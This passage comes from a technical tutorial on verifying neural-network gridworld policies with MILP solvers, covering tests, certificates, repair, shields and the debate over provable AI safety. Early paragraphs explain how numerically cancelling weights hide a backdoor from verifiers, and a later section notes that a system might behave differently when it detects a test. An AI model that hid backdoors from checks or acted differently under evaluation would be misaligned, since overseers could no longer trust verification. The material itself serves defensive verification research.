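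Such a huge weight is easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues also replaced it with a product of ordinary-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. These weights average about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2 with 50. For the smallest ω, the three solvers all missed the violation in at least 92 per cent of the networks in every group they tested, and for larger values they always missed it.

They then used the trick to hide a backdoor in the digit classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had found harmful changes to 4.38 per cent of the test images. The altered network shifts its answer by one digit if the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. MIPVerify still reported 4.38 per cent, although the correct figure is 100 per cent because the allowed changes of up to 0.1 can brighten that pixel past the threshold.

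As a defence, Zombori and colleagues change every weight by a tiny random amount, such as one part in a billion. The classifier's accuracy stays at 98.11 per cent, but the two large terms no longer cancel. About half the time, the change permanently disables the backdoor. In a network where the backdoor still worked after the change, the verifier found it for 98.3 per cent of the test images. Anyone checking a policy from an untrusted source can do the same, and should either repeat the process several times or deploy the altered network.

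In the running example, the same weights can produce different behaviour depending on the order in which a program adds terms. Suppose someone adds the terms + 10^20 − 10^20 to logit(right). At (2,0), a program that adds from left to right gets 0, which is less than logit(up) = 2, so the agent avoids the lava. A program that cancels the large terms first gets 2.5, so the agent walks into the lava. A verifier that controls its own rounding errors doesn't solve this problem if its proof is about the exact network. An attacker can design a policy that behaves as verified on one machine and differently on another.

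Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights. The borderline failures are also harder to produce in a gridworld, because positions are whole numbers and an attacker can't adjust them by tiny amounts until the margin almost disappears. In the running example, the margin between the two actions is at least 0.5 in every cell, which is millions of times larger than a typical single-precision rounding error. But a trained policy with billions of states may have near-ties in some of them.

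Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed numbers, which can remove floating-point rounding from the deployed network altogether. Suppose a policy has two hidden layers and whole-number inputs, and the user rounds all its weights and constants to multiples of 1/64. Every value in the network is then a multiple of 1/64^3, or 2^−18. Double precision represents such numbers exactly up to 2^35, about 34 billion. As long as no intermediate result exceeds this, ordinary additions and multiplications give the same logits in any order. The agent must then use the rounded weights, because rounding them may have changed some of its decisions.

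### Translation faults

The model can also encode the wrong network or the wrong environment. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers check the ONNX translation of a network, not the network itself. ONNX has no formal semantics, or precise mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Its documentation describes convolution in one sentence and refers readers to libraries such as PyTorch for details, so two programs can interpret the same file differently. Dense layers and ReLUs leave less room for such differences, and most faults in a gridworld search probably come from the parts the user writes.

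The table shows what four simple mistakes do to the search for the action right in the running example.

| Mistake | Lava | Correct result | Result with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network was trained on x/3 and y/3 but receives x and y | (2,0) | infeasible | (1,0) |
| The model swaps the two logits | (3,0) | (2,0) | infeasible |
| The model requires a margin of 0.001, but the agent goes right in a tie | (2,0) | (1,0) | infeasible |
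| The wall rule stops moves to the right at x = 2 instead of x = 3 | (3,0) | (2,0) | infeasible |

In the first row, the first-layer weights are 3 and −3, so raw coordinates raise the logits at (1,0) to 4.5 for right and 3 for up. The third row uses the earlier variant in which (1,0) has a tie.

The same mistake can cause either kind of error. If the logits are swapped in the model and the lava is at (2,0), the solver returns (1,0), and replay exposes the swap. A user who started with the lava at (3,0) would see only an infeasible result.

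### A test routine

The first test compares the encoded network with the original on many fixed states. The code below does this for the four-by-four agent. It uses the model m from the export step, which contains only the network block and its input links.

```python
m.test = pyo.Objective(expr=0)
solver = pyo.SolverFactory("cbc")
worst = 0.0

for x in range(4):
    for y in range(4):
        m.x.fix(x)
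        m.y.fix(y)
        result = solver.solve(m, load_solutions=False)
        if not pyo.check_optimal_termination(result):
            print("no solution at", (x, y))   # check L and U
            continue
        m.solutions.load_from(result)
        state = torch.tensor([[x, y]], dtype=torch.float32)
        with torch.no_grad():
            logits = net(state)[0]
        for k in range(2):
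            gap = abs(pyo.value(m.policy.outputs[k]) - logits[k].item())
            worst = max(worst, gap)

m.x.unfix()
m.y.unfix()
print("largest difference:", worst)
```

As Fischetti and Jo observed, a correct model of the network alone has a solution for every allowed input. If the solver reports that no solution exists, L or U is usually too tight. For a small policy, a difference of more than about 0.00001 between the model's logits and the original network's deserves an explanation. In a larger world, the user can test several thousand states, and the simulator's own code should prepare the input for the original network. The states must come from the whole legal set, because a test on states from recorded runs will miss the same states that the recorded limits exclude.

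This test can't detect swapped actions, because it compares the outputs by position and both lists have the same order. The second test therefore compares whole transitions. The user adds the choice and move constraints to the model, fixes the state, and solves for the next state. The agent's own selection code and the simulator then compute the next state from the same starting state. If the two results differ, the cause may be the order of the actions, the tie-break or the rules for walls.

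Random states rarely test unusual rules. On an empty 10 by 10 grid with one box, only 40 of the 9,900 states have the box against the outer wall and the agent positioned to push it into the wall. A thousand random states would include about four of these, and the policy may choose not to push in any of them. It is better to select such states deliberately and test every action in them, not only the one the policy chooses.

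The third test plants a known violation. The user picks a state, runs the agent to see where it goes, and marks that destination as forbidden. The search must return a counterexample. In the running example, the agent moves right from (1,2) to (2,2), so with (2,2) forbidden, the search for right must return (1,2). With the limits from recorded runs, it instead returns "infeasible", which exposes the mistake.

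The choice of state also matters. The agent moves up from (1,0) to (1,1), but both cells are on its usual path, so the solver would find a violation planted there even with the bad limits. The user should plant violations away from that path, in different parts of the grid and for every action, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

The fourth test allows for numerical error. To measure this error, the user runs the policy in single and double precision, on each type of hardware the agent may use and with different batch sizes, and records the largest difference in the logit margin. If that difference is 0.00002, a margin of 0.0001 is reasonable. To find clear counterexamples, the user adds this margin to the choice constraint, as before. To support an infeasible result, the user subtracts it and requires only logit(right) ≥ logit(up) − 0.0001. If even this search is infeasible, an error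 of up to 0.0001 in the logit margin can't make the agent go right in a state where that is forbidden.

With the lava at (2,0), the score for right is 0.5 lower than the score for up in the only relevant state, so the search is still infeasible with the margin subtracted. Jia and Rinard warn that such a margin does not guarantee a correct answer. The largest error the user measured may not be the largest possible, and the solver's own arithmetic can be wrong by more than the margin.

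The last test repeats the search with a second solver. This can reveal programming errors and tolerance problems, and if the solvers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both solvers receive the same constraints and round their calculations. The three solvers that Zombori and colleagues tested agreed and were all wrong. If a solver gives a wrong answer, the open-source tool MIP-DD can help the solver's developers by reducing the problem to a smaller one that still triggers the fault.

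### Proofs that a separate program can check

An exact solver avoids rounding errors, but it can still contain programming errors. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) therefore extends an exact version of SCIP to write a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. In the certificate format, called VIPR, each line of the proof either restates a constraint or follows from earlier lines by a simple rule. The rules allow the solver to add inequalities, round a bound when all the variables are whole numbers, and split the problem into cases.

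The earlier branch-and-bound search with the lava at (2,0) would give a short proof. One line for each value of d2 shows that h2 ≤ 0, another line combines the two cases, and the last adds the choice constraint to reach the contradiction 0.5 ≥ 1.

A checker only has to confirm each step, without knowing how the solver found it. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) uses exact SCIP and these certificates for a mathematical problem, where a result that depends on rounded arithmetic would not count as a proof.

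*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes a mode, now in an ordinary release of SCIP, that solves MILPs exactly, without tolerances. The user saves the Pyomo model as an LP or MPS file, sets SCIP's parameter `exact/enabled` to true before loading the file, and gives a file name for the certificate. SCIP comes with a certificate checker written in C++, and there is also a formally verified checker. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) describes another way to check the certificates, with an SMT solver.

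Solving exactly makes the search slower. On a standard collection of MILPs, with a limit of two hours per run, SCIP's exact mode solved 161 problems and its normal mode solved 342. Hojny and colleagues estimate that the exact mode is currently about ten times slower, although this varies greatly between problems. A third to a quarter of the speed would remain if the normal mode used only the features that the exact mode supports. These problems did not involve neural networks, so the figures are only a rough guide for a policy search.

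Before branching, SCIP simplifies the problem in a step called presolving, and the certificate covers only the simplified problem. If the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, a mistake in presolving would therefore go unnoticed. Switching presolving off should fix this, but it will probably make the search even slower.

In 2020, Jia and Rinard raised three objections to exact solvers for neural networks. The solvers might be too slow, L and U would also have to be calculated exactly, and the result would apply only to a network that runs without rounding. For a small gridworld policy, the last two are manageable. The user can widen L and U slightly to cover any rounding when calculating them, and can use weights that are multiples of 1/64 so that the deployed network doesn't round. Whether exact solving is fast enough depends on the policy, and a trial run is the easiest way to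 find out.

A certificate does not protect against the other errors, because it shows only that the result follows from the constraints. With the limits from recorded runs, exact SCIP should also report that the search for a step into the lava at (3,0) is infeasible. Its proof would pass every checker, even though some of the constraints wrongly exclude (2,0).

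## What a counterexample and an infeasible result each establish

Even if every answer from the solver is correct, a counterexample and an infeasible result support very different conclusions about the agent.

A replayed counterexample proves that this network takes a forbidden step from one state. At (2,0), the four-by-four agent moves right, into the lava, whatever the start state or horizon. The counterexample doesn't show how often the agent is in that state. A greedy agent that starts at (0,0) never reaches it. If a slippery floor swaps one move in ten for the other action, the agent visits (2,0) in 9 per cent of episodes. If the agent instead samples its actions from the softmax probabilities, it does so in 23.5 per cent.

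An infeasible result proves a conditional statement. The earlier proof by invariant shows that the agent never enters (3,0) if it starts at (0,0), the network has exactly these weights, the agent always takes the action with the highest logit, and every move has the effect that the transition rules describe. The invariant makes this hold at every step, whereas a proof by unrolling would cover only the steps up to its horizon. The safety specification is only that the agent never enters (3,0), so the proof covers no other harm.

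### Breaking the conditions one at a time

Each row of the table changes one condition and leaves the others as they were.

| Condition | In the proof | After the change | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | the constant in logit(right) is 0.5 | the constant is 1.1 | enters the lava at step 3 |
| Start set | (0,0) | (2,0) | enters the lava at step 1 |
| Action choice | greedy | sampled from the softmax | enters the lava in 14.6% of episodes |
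| Transition model | every move works | 10% of moves are swapped | enters the lava in 8.1% of episodes |
| Layout | lava at (3,0) | lava at (1,1) | enters the lava at step 2 |
| Specification | no lava | unchanged, but there is a vase at (2,1) | breaks the vase at step 3 |

Further training changes the weights. The agent avoids the lava for any value of the constant in logit(right) below 1. If the constant is just above 1, the agent prefers right at (1,0) and walks along the bottom row into the lava. A search with a horizon of 2 would still be infeasible for the new network, because the lava is three steps away.

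One proof can sometimes cover a range of networks. The constant is only added to the logit, so the model stays linear when the user makes the constant a variable. If it can range from 0.1 to 0.9, the invariant check is still infeasible. But ordinary training changes all the weights at once, including those that multiply the state, so the user has to search again afterwards.

The softmax figure is the probability, given earlier, of drawing right three times in a row. Some agents divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and a temperature below 1 makes the choice less random. A temperature of 0.1 lowers the probability of reaching the lava to 0.0066, but no positive temperature lowers it to zero. Many training methods sample actions to explore, so it is worth checking that sampling is off in the deployed program.

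The figure for swapped moves comes from the earlier slippery-floor example, in which the agent slips right at (1,0). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a general bound for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Three steps are enough here, because by then the agent is either in the lava or off the bottom row for good. With ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.729, and the true probability of staying out of the lava is 0.919. The bound holds but weakens quickly over longer runs. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, it falls to 0.37 over 100 steps. The solver also can't compute ε from the model, so the user has to get it from another source.

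The agent still takes the same path in a new layout. The lava could be in any of the 14 cells other than the start and the goal. The agent avoids the lava in nine of these layouts and walks into it in the other five.

Breaking the vase is a different kind of failure, because the proof that the agent never enters the lava remains valid. The agent breaks the vase in every episode, which anyone watching a single test run would see, but no solver setting can reveal it because the vase isn't in the model.

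### What test runs can rule out

Testing measures how often failures occur. As with random layouts, if n independent episodes contain no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. On the slippery floor, where 8.1 per cent of episodes end in the lava, 36 episodes have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If only one move in a million slips, the same chance requires about three million episodes.

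Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) show in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can complete random trials without a collision and still have unsafe inputs. They trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and selected the five best for each task. In the simpler task, where an agent crosses a two-dimensional area with obstacles, the five reached the target in 91 to 97 per cent of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials. A verifier then found unsafe inputs for all five.

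The two findings are compatible, because a hundred clean trials exclude only failure rates above about 3 per cent. In a later test without any protection, the five agents had collision rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent. If these are percentages of episodes, even the worst of the five would complete 100 trials without a collision slightly more than half the time. The verifier also searched the whole input domain, which can include situations that the agent rarely or never meets.

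Test results, too, depend on the conditions under which they were obtained. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. If human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such vehicles, the estimate may no longer hold. However, testing requires no written transition model and can use the real machine. For a gridworld agent, it is a good way to estimate the slip probability that the proof leaves out.

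### Finding faults

A counterexample from a multi-step search is a whole run, and most of the decisions in it may be harmless. Jain and colleagues automated the search for the faulty decision, which leads from a state where safety was still possible to one where it is not. They tested ReLU policies on planning and control problems.

The method first generates unsafe runs by simulation. Wherever chance decides the next state, it favours outcomes that look closer to a forbidden state. This produced many more unsafe runs than ordinary random sampling. The method then works backwards along each run and checks at each state whether some other policy could have stayed safe from there. It found a fault in 86 per cent of the unsafe runs, and almost always only one per run. The other 14 per cent presumably include runs where no policy could have guaranteed safety and runs that exceeded the limits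 of the analysis.

They also ask whether the agent could have stayed safe by changing just one decision in any run. The four-by-four agent could have done so at (2,0), because after one move up it reaches the goal without further changes. Such a fault may be easier to repair than one that needs a different plan.

### Repair and a fresh search

A counterexample gives the user a state and an action the agent should avoid in that state. The user can add it to the training data or change the weights directly. Either change may also affect how the agent behaves in other states.

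Two small repairs of the four-by-four agent show the risk. One lowers the constant in logit(right) from 0.5 to −0.1, and the other lowers the weight on h2 from 2 to 1.4. Either change reduces logit(right) at (2,0) from 2.5 to 1.9, below the logit of 2 for up, so the agent no longer steps into the lava there.

Changing the weight leaves the normal run from (0,0) unchanged, and the agent no longer gets stuck at (3,1). Changing the constant makes the agent go up at (0,0), so it climbs to (0,3) and pushes against the wall forever. If (0,3) also contained lava, this repair would have created a violation that the original agent didn't have. The user therefore has to repeat the safety search after every repair and check that the agent still reaches its goal.

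Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, built a complete loop of this kind. Their policies are sums of decision trees instead of neural networks. Each state leads to one leaf in every tree, and an action's score is the sum of its values in those leaves. For a fixed list of faulty states, the scores are linear in the leaf values. A MILP can therefore find the smallest total change that makes the policy choose a different action in every faulty state. (The same works for the last layer of a ReLU network, because the hidden neurons' outputs are constants once the state is fixed. Both repairs above are of this type.)

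The loop finds unsafe runs, locates the faults and repairs them. When simulation finds no new faults, a verifier looks for any that remain. Cascioli and colleagues tried the loop on 21 benchmark problems and measured most of the results on start states that the repair had not used. The table shows five of them.

| Benchmark | Start states where the policy is unsafe | Runs that reach the goal | Safety proof |
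|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft logistics, 5 jigs | 100% → 0% | 69.4% → 100% | yes |
| Truck on a one-way line, large | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% | no, time limit |
| Truck on an icy two-way line, small | 100% → 0% | 17.2% → 13.8% | yes |
| Stacking 8 blocks, first version | 1.1% → 0% | 92.0% → 77.7% | yes |
| Stacking 8 blocks, second version | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% | no, time limit |

In six of the 21 problems, a verifier proved the final policy safe. In 12 others, the policy became safer, but the verifier ran out of time or memory. The policies usually reached the goal at least as often as before. They did so less often in block stacking, where the repaired policies got stuck in loops, and slightly less often on the icy two-way line, according to figures from Cascioli and colleagues, who name only block stacking as an exception.

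That icy problem also shows why simulation alone isn't enough. Without the verifier, the loop stopped with 29.3 per cent of start states still unsafe. Repairs based on the verifier's counterexamples reduced this to zero.

The repairs also worked for states that were not on the list. On the large one-way line, the loop collected 11,349 faults. A simpler method that blocks only the listed state-action pairs left 95.3 per cent of start states unsafe, compared with 1.2 per cent after the leaf values were changed.

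Cascioli and colleagues prove that, with enough time and memory, their loop ends with a safe policy if the state space is finite and a safe policy exists. The proof relies on keeping all earlier faults on the list, so that a later repair can't bring them back. If no safe policy exists, the verifier may repeatedly return the same unsafe run, which contains no fault to repair.

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a similar loop for neural networks. Checking a repair normally means simulating whole runs, which is slow, so they train a second network, the safety critic, to predict how close a run from a given state will come to breaking the rule. Because the critic can be wrong, the loop retrains it on each new counterexample before using it to adjust the policy. The critic can also lose accuracy on old counterexamples,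 in which case the policy may return to its original weights and the loop never ends. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this.

If the repair loop ends and uses a complete verifier, the final policy is safe, but in general the loop is not guaranteed to end. Boetius and Leue present no experiments, so the evidence that repair works on policies comes from Cascioli and colleagues' work on decision trees.

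### Runtime shields

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any action that would break the rule, without changing the network's weights. For the four-by-four agent, the shield only has to send the agent up at (2,0). This also protects an agent that samples its actions, reducing its probability of entering the lava from 0.146 to zero.

The shield relies on the same transition model as the proof. If one move in ten is swapped, the agent can choose up at (2,0) and still slip into the lava, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. A shield that chooses up everywhere on the bottom row lowers the probability to 0.001. No shield can lower it to zero, because three slips in a row are always possible. Under worst-case slips, even the start cell is a lost state.

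Corsi and colleagues found that checking every action with a shield eliminated collisions for all five agents in their obstacle task. The shield made the agents 31 to 40 times slower but changed only 5 to 11 per cent of their actions, so Corsi and colleagues use verification to decide where it needs to run. Their method divides the input domain into regions and uses sampling to estimate which are safe. The verifier Marabou then checks those regions, and the shield is active only in the others. The obstacle task had about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, so the method groups them to tell more quickly whether the agent is in one.

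In a small gridworld, a shield can be a table of forbidden actions for each state, which takes almost no computation to check. But the replacement actions can lead the agent in circles or into states it rarely saw in training. A new search should therefore cover the agent and shield together, using the shielded actions in the transition rules.

### The dispute over guarantees for AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to base AI safety on conditional guarantees of this kind. Their position paper calls for three components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. In the gridworld search, these are the transition rules, the ban on lava and the solver.

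The main argument is that testing can't provide enough confidence that powerful systems are safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. Adversaries look for inputs that the testers missed, and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. The argument includes a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

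The paper rates each component on a scale of how much safety it would provide. An infeasible result from a reliable solver belongs at level 9 of 10 on the verifier scale. A rule such as "never step onto lava" belongs only at level 3 of 7 on the specification scale, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that plans to formally verify AI safety fail at the model and the specification, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and the physical world has no complete set of written rules. He gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the code would not fail because of its own bugs, but this proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions,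 so such a proof does not address the other 80 per cent.

Several of his objections correspond to conditions in the gridworld proof. One concerns the transition model. He argues that a model would have to simulate the human body for years to predict whether a new virus would harm people, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Another concerns the start set, because a physical model needs detailed data about the current state of the world. A third concerns the weights, because a proof about a machine is useful only if the user's machine is the one in the proof. A gridworld user can check this by comparing two files, which a customer using a chatbot over the internet can't do.

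Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing every plausible human response, just as the model of the slippery floor allows every slip. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Finally, they say that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

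The slippery grid shows a drawback of the first reply. Once the model allows every slip, no policy can be proved safe from (0,0). The second reply doesn't show that people will have such a model in time or be able to inspect it. Dickson doubts that AI will help much with modelling until it surpasses human experts, and he thinks that would be too late.

A reader objects, in a comment published with Dickson's essay, that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulated body. The objection is fair for that example, where the rule resembles a list of forbidden cells. But such a list also omits any harmful sequence that nobody has thought of, just as the ban on lava omits the vase. Dickson also quotes a broader aim from Dalrymple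 and colleagues' paper, to prove that the risk from a given sequence stays below a set bound, and his objection applies fully to that aim.

Researchers disagree about how much to expect from proofs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds. As evidence that proofs are possible, he describes a small neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned it into Python code, and a formal proof showed that the algorithm is correct for all numbers. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks that many papers overstate what it can do.

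Researchers who verify policies also treat the world model as an open problem. In 2026, Marzari and colleagues noted that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while real systems face disturbances and changing conditions. They also listed rare failures over long horizons as an unsolved problem, because worst-case methods either miss or exaggerate them. This supports Dickson's view of where the difficulty lies for open-ended systems, but it is a weaker objection to narrow rules about machines whose behaviour engineers can fully describe.

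### From a gridworld policy to a language-model agent

A current language-model agent reads and writes text, and other programs execute some of what it writes as commands. It differs from a gridworld policy in ways that affect almost every condition of the proof.

The most obvious difference between a gridworld policy and a language model is size. A gridworld policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has roughly ten thousand weights, and even that can be slow to analyse over several steps. Language models have billions of weights or more.

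Most language models also have a different architecture, the Transformer, which uses attention to combine information from different parts of the text. Attention multiplies values that both depend on the input, and it applies softmax inside the network. The gridworld search could drop softmax because it was the policy's last step and didn't change the order of the logits. In a Transformer, later calculations use softmax's outputs, so the encoding has to include it. Fixing every neuron as on or off therefore doesn't make the network linear, so the exact MILP encoding of a ReLU network doesn't apply. Marzari and colleagues add that these models work with histories of varying length, which existing methods struggle to represent.

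The greedy condition also often fails for language models, because they commonly sample each word or part of a word from a softmax. A harmful command may then be very unlikely rather than impossible, so the useful question is how likely it is.

The transition model is the hardest part to replace for a language-model agent. In a gridworld, a move right has one destination, which a script can look up. An agent's command may change files, send messages or affect what a person does next, and nobody has a complete set of rules for the results. Without such rules, a verifier can check properties of a command's text, but not most of the command's consequences.

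Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows the verifier to check the system's output instead of proving something about the network, which avoids the problems of the network's size and architecture. In one of their examples, a language model translates a program from C to Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to behave like the C program and to avoid certain security flaws. Both programs follow precise rules, so a proof about the translation is possible in principle, however the model produced it. They note that this works for some simple cases and that the general problem remains unsolved.
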